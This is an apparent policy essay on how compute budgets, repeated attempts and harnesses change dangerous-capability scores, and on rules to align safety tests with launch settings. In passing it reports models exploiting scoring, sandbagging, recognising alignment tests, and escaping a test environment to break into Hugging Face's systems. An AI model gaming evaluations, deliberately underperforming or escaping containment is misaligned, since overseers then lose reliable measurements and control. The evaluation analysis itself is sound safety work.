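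OpenAI left Pro out of the chart for this test and gave its score in a sentence underneath. The result did not affect safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High for biology. But a difference like this could have mattered for a model close to its first High classification, as o3 was.

The biochemistry result is probably more informative. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the Pro setting added 6.94 more, about five times as much. Someone who followed only the ordinary scores would have concluded that little had changed and underestimated what a paying customer could get. OpenAI published no GPT-5.4 Pro score in this comparison, and that model may have had a similar advantage over its own ordinary version, so the combined gain of about eight points doesn't show that the technology improved by that much.

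Neither version came close to the 30-point rise that OpenAI had set in advance as a reason to investigate further. Pro's improvement was 27% of GPT-5.4's score, which would be close to the threshold if "30%" meant a relative increase, but OpenAI's calculation uses percentage points. OpenAI also says that these biochemistry skills are correlated with biological risk but don't contribute to it directly.

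With GPT-5, the extra compute seems to have made less difference. OpenAI reports that none of the tested models reached the 80% baseline on tacit knowledge or the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. It says the strongest model on TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding errors in unpublished lab protocols, was the ordinary gpt-5-thinking, which scored one point higher than o3. If Pro was among the tested models, as OpenAI's account implies, its parallel compute changed none of these outcomes.

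Those results are also relevant to o3-pro, which was not tested. SecureBio found that the ordinary versions of GPT-5 and o3 were about equally capable in biology, so if GPT-5 didn't pass the expert baselines even in its Pro version, it is somewhat less likely that o3-pro would have passed them. This is not a strong argument, because o3 had the highest score of all on the tacit-knowledge test, the test on which GPT-5.5 Pro later passed the baseline.

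The scores support a modest version of the proxy rule, because OpenAI's classifications would have been the same with either set of published results. But the two sets of scores were not always close, so the rule may fail when the ordinary model is near a threshold, even if it works for models far from one.

### AI research and Astra Pro

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 were below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. But its written results for the tests behind these conclusions include no scores for GPT-5.5 Pro.

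At least one of the tests, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, allowed only a single attempt. It consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model gets the code and records from the time and has to explain what went wrong. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three models compared in the GPT-5.5 card, with 5.8%. Several attempts could help, because an engineer can often check a diagnosis by rerunning the experiment.

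Even so, GPT-5.5 Pro was probably well below the High threshold. The ordinary GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on OpenAI's debugging test, and Astra later scored 78.05% and was still below High. If the scoring was comparable, Pro would have had to beat the ordinary model by more than 27 points just to match Astra, about four times its gain in biochemistry.

Astra has no such margin. When it launched, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI would offer a Pro version to paying customers. A gain of seven points, like the one in biochemistry, would raise Astra's debugging score to about 85%. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's threshold, so they can't say whether that score would exceed it. The real gain could be much smaller or much larger, because fixing software bugs is so different from answering biochemistry questions.

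Extra compute seems less likely to change Astra's other classifications. OpenAI already rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level. In biology, the test Astra came closest to passing was the virus-shell test, where it scored 0.528 and OpenAI reports 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since Astra is a much stronger model than Sol but did no better on that test, running Astra several times may not help much either. A separate Pro result would therefore be most useful on the debugging test, where the ordinary model's score is high and more attempts could plausibly raise it.

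## How far attempts, compute and tools can move a safety finding

A stronger test setting changes a safety conclusion only if it moves the score across the capability threshold. In hacking, more computing power can raise scores enough to do this, and in one UK government test no model succeeded without it. There is much less evidence for biology. Extra attempts probably help less there, because an attacker often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In AI research tasks, how much a stronger setting helps depends on whether the model can measure its own progress.

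Suppose a developer will treat a model as dangerous once it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. In a test with one attempt per task and a modest token budget, model A scores 5% and model B scores 45%. If a stronger setting adds 12 percentage points to each score, A rises to 17% and B to 57%. A is still below the threshold, but B is above it, so the first test led to the wrong conclusion about B.

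The gain could also be much larger than 12 points. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A gain of that size would leave Model A below a threshold of 50% but take it past a threshold of 20%. So a low score is reassuring only if the developer has some idea of how much a stronger setting would add.

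### Token budgets in simulated attacks

AISI's best-known test network, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's computer systems. An attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The network contains common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused passwords, and nobody defends it.

The models AISI tested on its simulated networks were still improving at 100 million tokens, and OpenAI reports that performance at that budget was up to 59% better than at 10 million. OpenAI doesn't name the model behind that figure or say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If a model completed 10 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, a relative gain would take it to about 16 steps, and a gain in percentage points would take it to about 29.

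On the same network, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would therefore have concluded that none of the models could complete it, although some did when only the token budget was raised.

More tokens don't help every model, though. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), plotted the progress of five models on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were beyond it. If a developer has a curve like that and a score well below the threshold, a larger budget of the same kind probably wouldn't change its conclusion. (Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off too, but at a high score.)

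The number of runs can also change a finding. In AISI's tests before release, GPT-5.5 completed the network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a tester making only five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing no success. AISI has often made just five runs per model at the 100-million-token budget, presumably because long runs are slow and expensive. In AISI's later testing, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, but with so few runs, the difference could easily be chance.

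On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimated how long a task could take a skilled person before a model's chance of solving it fell below 80%. For the best models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for a dangerous-capability threshold.

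AISI also found that the success rate rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the budget. In its example, the rate rises from 5% to 30% as the budget doubles about 4.6 times, or roughly 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the model would pass a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens. A developer would need runs at a few budgets to estimate this, and the estimate would hold only if the success rate kept rising at the same pace.

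The necessary runs need not be expensive. In AISI's tests of models released up to November 2025, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five such runs on each of 71 tasks, the number McFadyen and colleagues used, would cost about $3,550. Newer models may cost more per token, and the longest simulated attacks need larger token budgets. Even so, cost alone doesn't seem a good reason for a large developer to test with only one small token budget before ruling out hacking ability.

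Weak settings can also distort comparisons between a new model and an older one, such as those Anthropic has used to rule out dangers. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget. Among models from the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A comparison at a low budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is.

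### Keeping track of a long attack

A large token budget is of little use if the model loses track of what it has already tried. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long attack produces far more. Compaction replaces older parts of the record with a summary so that the model can continue. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote such a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. The summary may leave out something the model needs later, such as why an earlier fix failed.

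OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction and concluded that a harness without it would understate what some models can do, but OpenAI's text doesn't state the size of the improvement. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 scored 93.33% and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 73.33%. In the system card, OpenAI attributes this lead to the newer model's persistence. The card doesn't compare GPT-5.5 with and without compaction, so the 20-point difference can't be read as the effect of the harness.

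The card's scoring method could also hide much of that effect, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. If compaction raises a model's success rate on a scenario from 20% to 60%, the published result would hardly change, because the chance of passing was already 97%. If compaction raises the rate from 1% to 5%, the chance of passing goes from 15% to 56%. A better harness therefore mainly changes results on scenarios that the model almost never solves, and GPT-5.5 failed only one of the 15.

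Settings interact, so a developer can't simply add up their separate effects. A weak harness may not lower the pass rate on easier scenarios with 16 trials, and compaction may never start if the token budget is small.

### What one attempt says about four

OpenAI's results for SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering benchmark, show why a reader can't calculate the score for several attempts from a single-attempt score alone. The calculation in the table assumes that every task is equally hard for the model and that attempts are independent.

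| Model | One attempt | Four attempts, calculated | Four attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.98% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% |

Sol's chance of failing a single attempt is 44.1%. Under those assumptions, its chance of failing four in a row is 0.441^4, or 3.8%, which gives the calculated score of 96.2%. Sol actually failed all four attempts on 31.3% of the tasks, about eight times the calculated share.

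The likely reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Sol's two measured scores would fit a benchmark where it always solves 41% of the tasks, never solves about 29%, and has an even chance on the rest. Four attempts would help only with that last group. Other mixtures would fit too, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

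A model with a single-attempt score of p could score anywhere from p to 1 − (1 − p)^4 with four attempts. If the single-attempt score is 20%, the range is 20% to 59%, so a reader who knows only that score couldn't tell whether the model would pass a 50% threshold with four attempts. The developer has the results for each task, so it could work this out.

Correcting Astra's single-attempt score with results from Sol, an older model, would not have worked either. Allowing four attempts instead of one eliminated 29% of Sol's failures but 93% of Astra's. Applying Sol's 29% reduction to Astra would have given a predicted four-attempt score of about 91.5%, whereas Astra scored 99.2%.

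AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks show a similar shortfall. The model scored 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five, whereas the simple formula predicts 99.6% with five. The uncertainties are large, at 15.9 and 12.9 points respectively. Still, the gain of nearly 24 points would have put the model over any threshold set between the two scores.

### Biology, where answers are harder to check

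Outside hacking, the effect of stronger settings depends on the kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks, and their average gains, in percentage points, differ widely:

| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 | +18.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +11.7 | +2.8 |
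| TerminalBench (command-line work) | +1.3 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | +0.3 | +28.3 |

The researchers compared each benchmark's usual published token limit with their own larger limit of up to 30 million tokens. To test repeated attempts, they split the same total budget among ten runs and gave credit if any run succeeded. The FrontierMath results come from only 12 tasks, and the gain from a larger budget varied a lot between models.

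The two software benchmarks showed only small gains, but their usual limits, about 7 million and 16 million tokens, were already generous. Tokens still matter for coding. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. A developer that tests at 1 million may therefore miss a substantial gain that testing at 16 million would capture.

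There seems to be no published study that isolates the effect of extra attempts on tests of biological weapons risk. HealthBench is the closest substitute, because it also tests expert advice that a program can't check by running it. Larger compute budgets barely changed its scores, while ten attempts raised them by 28 points. But that gain depends on recognising the best answer. The test does this with grading criteria written by doctors, which a patient who receives ten pieces of advice wouldn't have.

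The models weren't good at recognising their best answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer within a run, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. So a novice who can't judge the answers might still get some of the benefit of repeated attempts, though the pilot provides no direct evidence about weapons.

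OpenAI gives another reason to care about single attempts in biology, which is that experiments are expensive and errors accumulate from one step to the next. It therefore set the level of concern at 50% correct in a GPT-5.5 test on choosing proteins that bind to a target. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time if the model gets each step right half the time, and 59% of the time if it gets each step right 90% of the time. An attacker who can't check each step before continuing needs a reliable model, so pass@10 would exaggerate the danger.

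That argument is weaker when a computer can score the result. In another test, GPT-5.5 designed DNA sequences, and other programs predicted how strongly certain proteins would bind to them. An attacker with similar programs could generate many sequences and keep the best. OpenAI's threshold was beating a freely available design method 80% of the time, and GPT-5.5 fell well short. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model could score its own designs and try again. Letting it do so is the change in setting most likely to raise the result.

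Test settings matter in biology too. GPT-5.5 Pro's narrow pass on the tacit-knowledge test shows that extra compute can move a score across a threshold even without a tool for checking answers.

### AI research, where some tasks keep score

On some AI research tasks, such as the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, a model can usually check its current score as it works, so a harness can make several attempts and submit the best. METR researchers expected the gains from additional attempts to fade quickly because the models seemed weak. But *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by joelbkr and colleagues at METR, reports that scores kept rising as they collected more attempts. The score within a single attempt usually leveled off with time, so the benefit came from starting again.

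The post also discusses PostTrainBench, which OpenAI cut from ten hours to five for Astra. In the full version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, although this doesn't prove that the extra time was the cause.

This complicates the objection to OpenAI's five-hour limit. If Astra also stopped early, a ten-hour limit would have changed nothing, and OpenAI would have needed a harness that kept the model working. The shorter test may have held Astra back if it worked until the limit, but OpenAI doesn't say how long the runs lasted. Readers therefore can't judge how strong the elicitation was from a time limit alone.

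Comparisons between AI and people can also depend on time and the number of attempts. In the original PaperBench study, people with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best AI, but they had four times as long and their score was the best of three attempts. Models of that period levelled off after a few hours, so more time might not have helped them. joelbkr expects that models from April 2026 would make better use of extra time, but presents no new PaperBench runs to show this.

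It isn't clear how far these gains extend. AISI notes that METR's results suggest large budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks, and joelbkr says METR doesn't know where the limits are. More attempts seem most useful for experiments that use few resources and have a visible score, such as trying 20 ways to make a program faster. They are probably less useful for deciding which research question is worth pursuing, because no program scores that decision.

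In tests for self-improvement thresholds, the same stronger setting could have very different effects within one safety report. Allowing several attempts might substantially raise a model's score for optimising code, where it can measure the result, but do little for its score on diagnosing a failed experiment if it can't rerun it. OpenAI tests both coding and diagnosis, so a reader can't apply one correction to all the tests.

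### When the score is too high

Stronger elicitation can also produce a score that overstates what a model can do. METR's correction of GPT-5.4's time horizon, from about 13 hours to about 6 without the successes that came from exploiting the scoring, could have changed a safety finding. If a developer had set a threshold of 8 hours, the first figure would have put GPT-5.4 above it and the corrected figure would have put it below. (METR's usual figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success.)

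Overestimating a model's ability can lead a company to impose safeguards that the model doesn't need, or to advertise an ability it doesn't have. METR therefore uses software and people to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before it publishes an estimate. A developer that raises the token budget or the number of attempts needs similar checks, or it may count successful cheating as an improvement in the model's ability.

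A capability estimate can remain uncertain even when cheating is counted as failure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's long-task estimate for the model was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the higher figure is not usable. But 11.3 hours could be too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Before using the lower figure to rule out a capability, a developer would need to rerun the tasks where the model cheated, with the shortcuts closed.

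## Rules proposed to keep the two kinds of report consistent

None of the main policies on elicitation plainly requires developers to test for danger with settings at least as strong as those they advertise. Existing rules base safety tests on what an attacker could do or on the strongest settings available, and many are commitments that companies set for themselves. The EU's code of practice comes closest to a consistency rule because it requires signatories to match their tests to the way people are expected to use the model.

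Of the proposed rules, the most useful for OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.4 Pro would have been the requirement to test every version on sale or explain why not. Disclosing the test settings would have been enough for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's other disputed release.

### What a safety test should match

A rule that safety tests must match the settings advertised at launch leaves little to argue about. The developer has already shown that the settings work and that it can afford them, anyone can look them up in the launch post, and nobody has to guess who might misuse the model. A safety test with weaker settings also misses something any subscriber could do. But launch settings can be weak too. If OpenAI had only needed to match its launch settings for o3-mini, it could have reported a coding score about 12 points lower than the 61% in the system card.

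Matching testers to the likely attackers ties the test more closely to the harm. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this "human-bounding elicitation". Testers stand in for the attackers, and if they are at least as capable, their best result is an upper bound on what the attackers could achieve. The post's example is 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists and are probably more skilled, and they can read the same published techniques for getting more out of a model.

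A test score is a lower bound on the most anyone could do with a model, but it can still be an upper bound on what a particular group, weaker than the testers, can do with it. If 100 experts spend a month failing to get a working attack out of a model, an amateur with a subscription will probably fail too, though a government might succeed.

The bound also holds only while conditions stay the same. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as techniques improve. That works if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond to a worrying result. It works much less well after the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are published, because the developer can't take them back.

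For AI self-improvement, the relevant users are the developer's own researchers, not outside attackers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the High threshold at an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Tests for this threshold should therefore match the settings OpenAI's researchers have at work.

A developer that tests with the strongest settings available doesn't have to predict who the attackers will be. A low score counts as evidence about everyone with fewer resources, and the test leaves some margin for attackers to improve after the release. But a developer could always spend more, and testing with a budget that no real attacker has would exaggerate the danger.

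For a model on public sale, these answers are largely compatible. An attacker can buy whatever a customer can, so a test that matches a capable attacker has to use settings at least as strong as those on sale. It usually also needs repeated attempts, custom software and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It is therefore sensible to treat the settings on sale as a minimum and aim to match the attacker's. When nobody knows who the attackers will be, the strongest settings available are a cautious substitute.

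### The wording now in force

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that its tests should "approximate the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". It uses the "highest-capability tier of system settings", a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". The tests should also reflect the access an attacker would have, so OpenAI would fine-tune a model if it planned to release the weights. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability.

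The clause doesn't mention launch posts, but its "highest-capability tier" would seem to include a Pro version sold for maximum performance. The framework doesn't define the phrase, so OpenAI could reply that it means the highest effort setting of the ordinary model. The company could also say that giving the ordinary model many attempts approximates Pro well enough.

Some thresholds specify a setting. One route to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns a "tool-augmented" model, and one route to the Critical threshold for biology involves connecting the model to laboratory equipment. A test without tools can't by itself rule out either route, however many attempts the model gets.

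A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and hardly covers the tests. That criticism seems fair regarding which tests OpenAI runs and which scores would concern it, but the wording on elicitation is fairly specific. The wording may also change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the document. OpenAI was still using it when it classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

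OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, is meant to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. It repeats that a single round of elicitation is a lower bound "rather than a ceiling", but doesn't repeat the promises about the highest settings and the best scaffolds. It adds that OpenAI uses safety margins and has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI's elicitation promises are therefore more specific in the document it keeps for its own purposes than in the one it wrote to comply with the law.

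Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, bases its thresholds on arguments for safety. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For novel chemical and biological weapons, that argument would probably have to cover well-resourced attackers with stolen or modified weights. This implies testing the model after fine-tuning, since they could fine-tune it themselves, but Anthropic doesn't state that as a rule in the recommendation.

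The broadest clause is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches "both the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected use context". Examples include changing the compute, tools, scaffolding and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. A model's expected use presumably includes the versions its developer sells, so the clause covers deployed settings, though it does not specifically cover advertised scores.

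Developers don't have to sign the code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Act's rules for these models applied to new releases from August 2025, but enforcement was not due to start until 2 August 2026, about five months after the release of GPT-5.4 Pro and a month before Astra's.

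### Five rules and two releases

The rules below run from the least to the most demanding.

| Rule | Whom it binds now | Likely change for GPT-5.4 Pro | Likely change for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the settings in both documents | Nobody | Details of Pro's parallel compute | Effort, attempts and budgets in the research and biology tests |
| Use at least the launch settings in safety tests (implied, not stated) | Signatories of the EU code, on one reading | Safety scores for Pro | None in cyber; unclear elsewhere |
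| Test every released version or justify the proxy | OpenAI, under its own policy, with wide discretion | Pro scores, or a reason for leaving them out | The same for Astra Pro |
| Use the strongest credible elicitation and label a still-rising score a lower bound | Signatories of the EU code; OpenAI under its own policy | Pro scores with repeated attempts | Longer research tests, with scores at several budgets |
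| Let outsiders rerun the tests | Signatories of the EU code, with exemptions | An independent score for Pro | An independent check of the debugging test |

### Disclosing the settings

STREAM, a voluntary checklist that Reed and colleagues helped write, covers this rule's requirements for dangerous-capability reports on chemical and biological tests, including how the developer elicited the model's performance.

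In May 2026, OpenAI recommended that standards for outside evaluations require similar details, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Besides the basic settings, it wants evaluators to report the number of turns, the time taken, the cost, how closely the test matches the broader claim, and, where possible, the expected cost per success. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. That is cheap for a serious attacker who can tell which run worked, even though a 2% success rate may look reassuring.

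Neither STREAM nor OpenAI's advice covers launch posts, so a duty to disclose test settings in both launch posts and dangerous-capability reports is only implied. But the reasoning applies to launch posts too, because readers can't compare the two documents if they know the settings in only one.

Disclosure in safety reports varies widely. When the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in late 2025, it found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. For its AI research tests, it reported budgets of either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentioned scaffolding, prompting and special versions of the model, but didn't specify which tests used them. The Astra card has much the same gap.

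For Astra, this rule would have added the most useful information for the least work. Readers would have known the effort level and number of attempts behind the 78.05% debugging score, and whether the model could use the note-keeping feature that OpenAI advertised at launch. They would also have known the time and token limits on the virus-shell test, where Astra came closest to a biology threshold. These details might have shown that the tests were strong.

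Disclosure would have helped less for GPT-5.4 Pro. The title of the safety report already made clear that it covered the Thinking version. OpenAI could have added how many lines of reasoning Pro runs and how it combines them. Readers could then have judged whether the tests of Thinking were generous enough to cover Pro, but they still would have had no safety scores for Pro.

### Launch settings as a minimum

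Nobody seems to have proposed this rule in exactly these words. Mowshowitz came close when he asked to see o3-pro on OpenAI's safety charts, and the EU code's phrase "expected use context" implies something similar.

In a post, OpenAI asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to treat its coding agent, Codex, as a "common floor". This means running at least a baseline through "the same agentic interface users are likely to rely on", not only through a stripped-down one, though evaluators can still use a better harness. OpenAI doesn't promise in the post to do the same for its own system cards. But if outsiders need Codex to avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI's own testers presumably do too.

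A consistency rule would have to compare settings rather than scores, because launch posts and system cards often report different tests. A developer could list the effort level, parallel compute, tools and harness it used for its launch results, then confirm that the settings for each safety test were at least as strong, or explain any exception. Blocking web access would be a reasonable exception for a test whose answers are online.

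Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to run the safety tests at GPT-5.4 Pro's setting as well, because it published benchmark scores for Pro. This would have filled the gap that Mahajan and Wang noticed. It probably wouldn't have changed the safeguards, because the ordinary model was already at the High level for hacking and was probably far below it for self-improvement.

OpenAI already met this standard in Astra's cyber tests wherever the settings can be compared. Whether it did so in the research tests depends on settings that it did not report. If it tested Astra at maximum effort with the context tools it advertised, the rule would have changed nothing. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to rerun the tests, and the 41-bug debugging test seems the most likely to have given a different result.

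### Testing every version on sale

Miles Brundage's objection to the release of o3-pro amounted to a mild form of this rule. OpenAI later adopted part of the idea by running some of its tests on Pro versions, but it doesn't always explain why it skips the rest.

The Preparedness Framework also contains a version of the rule. OpenAI applies the framework to any release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. Examples include new frontier models and significant new features that make an earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". When it's unclear whether the framework covers a release, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

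Under that wording, OpenAI had a fair reason not to retest GPT-5.4 Pro for the High level in biology and hacking, because it already treated its models as High in both. The open questions were whether extra compute could take Pro to Critical in either area, or to High in self-improvement. The rule would have required OpenAI to publish Pro's results on those questions or explain why it didn't need them. This requirement seems practical, since OpenAI published some Pro results for GPT-5.5 the next month.

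A useful explanation would include evidence that the ordinary model is a strong proxy for Pro. OpenAI could report the ordinary model's score with at least as many attempts as Pro has lines of reasoning, and run both versions on a small sample of tasks to check that the scores agree. If Pro did much better than expected on the sample, OpenAI would run the full test.

For Astra, the Pro version's score on the debugging test would matter most, because it could have changed the published classification. The ordinary model was already solving most of the bugs, and Pro might have solved several more. In November, OpenAI classified a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for self-improvement. The later model may be much better, so this doesn't show that the earlier Astra was close to the threshold, but it makes a Pro score for the earlier model more interesting.

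### The strongest credible setup

OpenAI recommends that evaluators making capability claims use "the strongest credible elicitation setup". If the score is still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI recommends presenting it as the model's performance under that harness and budget, "not as a measured capability ceiling". This is advice, but OpenAI makes a similar promise about its own tests in the Preparedness Framework, and the EU code requires its signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation.

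OpenAI defines maximum elicitation as finding the strongest credible result "under a defined budget". The word "credible" limits a task that would otherwise have no end. An evaluator therefore has to decide what a capable attacker could spend before deciding what counts as the strongest setup. The budget also needs a justification, because otherwise a developer could define a small one.

The second half of the rule is easy to satisfy without telling readers much. OpenAI already describes all of Astra's results as lower bounds, but that description fits both a score that stopped rising long ago and one that was still rising fast. Readers could distinguish the two if they had results at several budgets. OpenAI provided such results for Astra on ExploitGym by plotting them against the number of tokens.

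The rule would have required the same for OpenAI's self-improvement tests. OpenAI would also have needed to run PostTrainBench for the full ten hours, or show that Astra had stopped improving within five. On MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI would have needed to give Astra the harness with extra compute, as long as the harness didn't use the hidden test data. These changes might have raised the scores a lot, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the scores would have crossed the threshold.

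GPT-5.4 Pro would have had to be tested with repeated attempts as well as a single run. Figures like those Irregular reported for the Thinking version would have shown whether Pro solved anything that Thinking could not solve in many attempts.

No test setting guarantees a good measurement if a model deliberately does badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task to draw out its real ability, but warns that this may fail if the model also sandbags in training without the developer noticing. At the time of writing, Redwood considered models incapable of targeted sandbagging.

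OpenAI describes a later test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, let GPT-5.5 understand that high scores might lead its developers to remove the capability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly and showed little sign of holding back. The test gives some reason for concern, however, because in 52% of the samples the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

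### Reruns by outsiders

The EU code also requires independent external evaluations, because published settings don't prove that a developer ran a test well. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories are exempt if they can't find a qualified evaluator or if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

That second exemption depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks, so weak settings could help a developer qualify. AISI's tests showed that small token budgets can hide a newer model's lead, so a developer that relies on the exemption should compare both models at a high budget.

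Company policies leave more to the company's judgement. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it promises outside capability tests "when available and feasible". Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports. A reviewer can question the test settings in a report, but that is not the same as rerunning the tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes strengthening public institutions so that they can test models before release, which would provide testers the developer doesn't choose.

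OpenAI gave outsiders much more access in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four firms can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models where their work requires it. The assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they may not repeat the dangerous-capability tests.

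Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect what they can check.

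Rerunning Astra's debugging test would require similar access, since the 41 bugs come from OpenAI's own research. An embedded team could vary the effort and the number of attempts, then publish the scores without revealing the code. Outsiders could retest GPT-5.4 Pro more easily where the tests are public, as Mahajan and Wang did by accident with its predecessor. But ordinary access wouldn't let them switch off the safeguards or use OpenAI's unpublished questions.

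### Objections to the rules

Cost is a reasonable objection to some of the rules. Stating the effort level costs almost nothing, and the accidental run of GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $6,000, but expert sessions and attacks that last for days are much more expensive. OpenAI says that building a special harness for every task and model would be ideal but is currently impractical. Developers could limit the cost by saving their most expensive methods for claims that a model is below a threshold, particularly when a cheaper test puts the model close to that threshold.

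There are two security objections. First, a detailed harness may be too sensitive to publish, but a developer can still show it to outside evaluators or regulators. Second, strong tests can themselves be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that its models were running with reduced safeguards, to allow full testing of their cyber abilities, when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A developer may therefore have a good reason to keep a test offline even if this lowers the score, but it should report the restriction and allow for it in the conclusion, because a real attacker would have internet access.

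Changing the settings whenever better ones appear also makes scores harder to compare over time. OpenAI notes that switching the harness to Anthropic's Claude Code changed scores and costs on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A developer can use a fixed setup to track the trend and a stronger one to reach its safety conclusion. Whenever it changes the fixed setup, it can also retest one older model to show how much of a gain comes from the new settings.

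The rule about launch settings gives companies an incentive to advertise weaker settings or leave out an awkward score, because advertising a strong setup would oblige them to use it in safety tests. Competition would discourage this on popular coding benchmarks, where a lower score could drive customers away, but less so in biology or hacking, where few buyers choose a model by its score.

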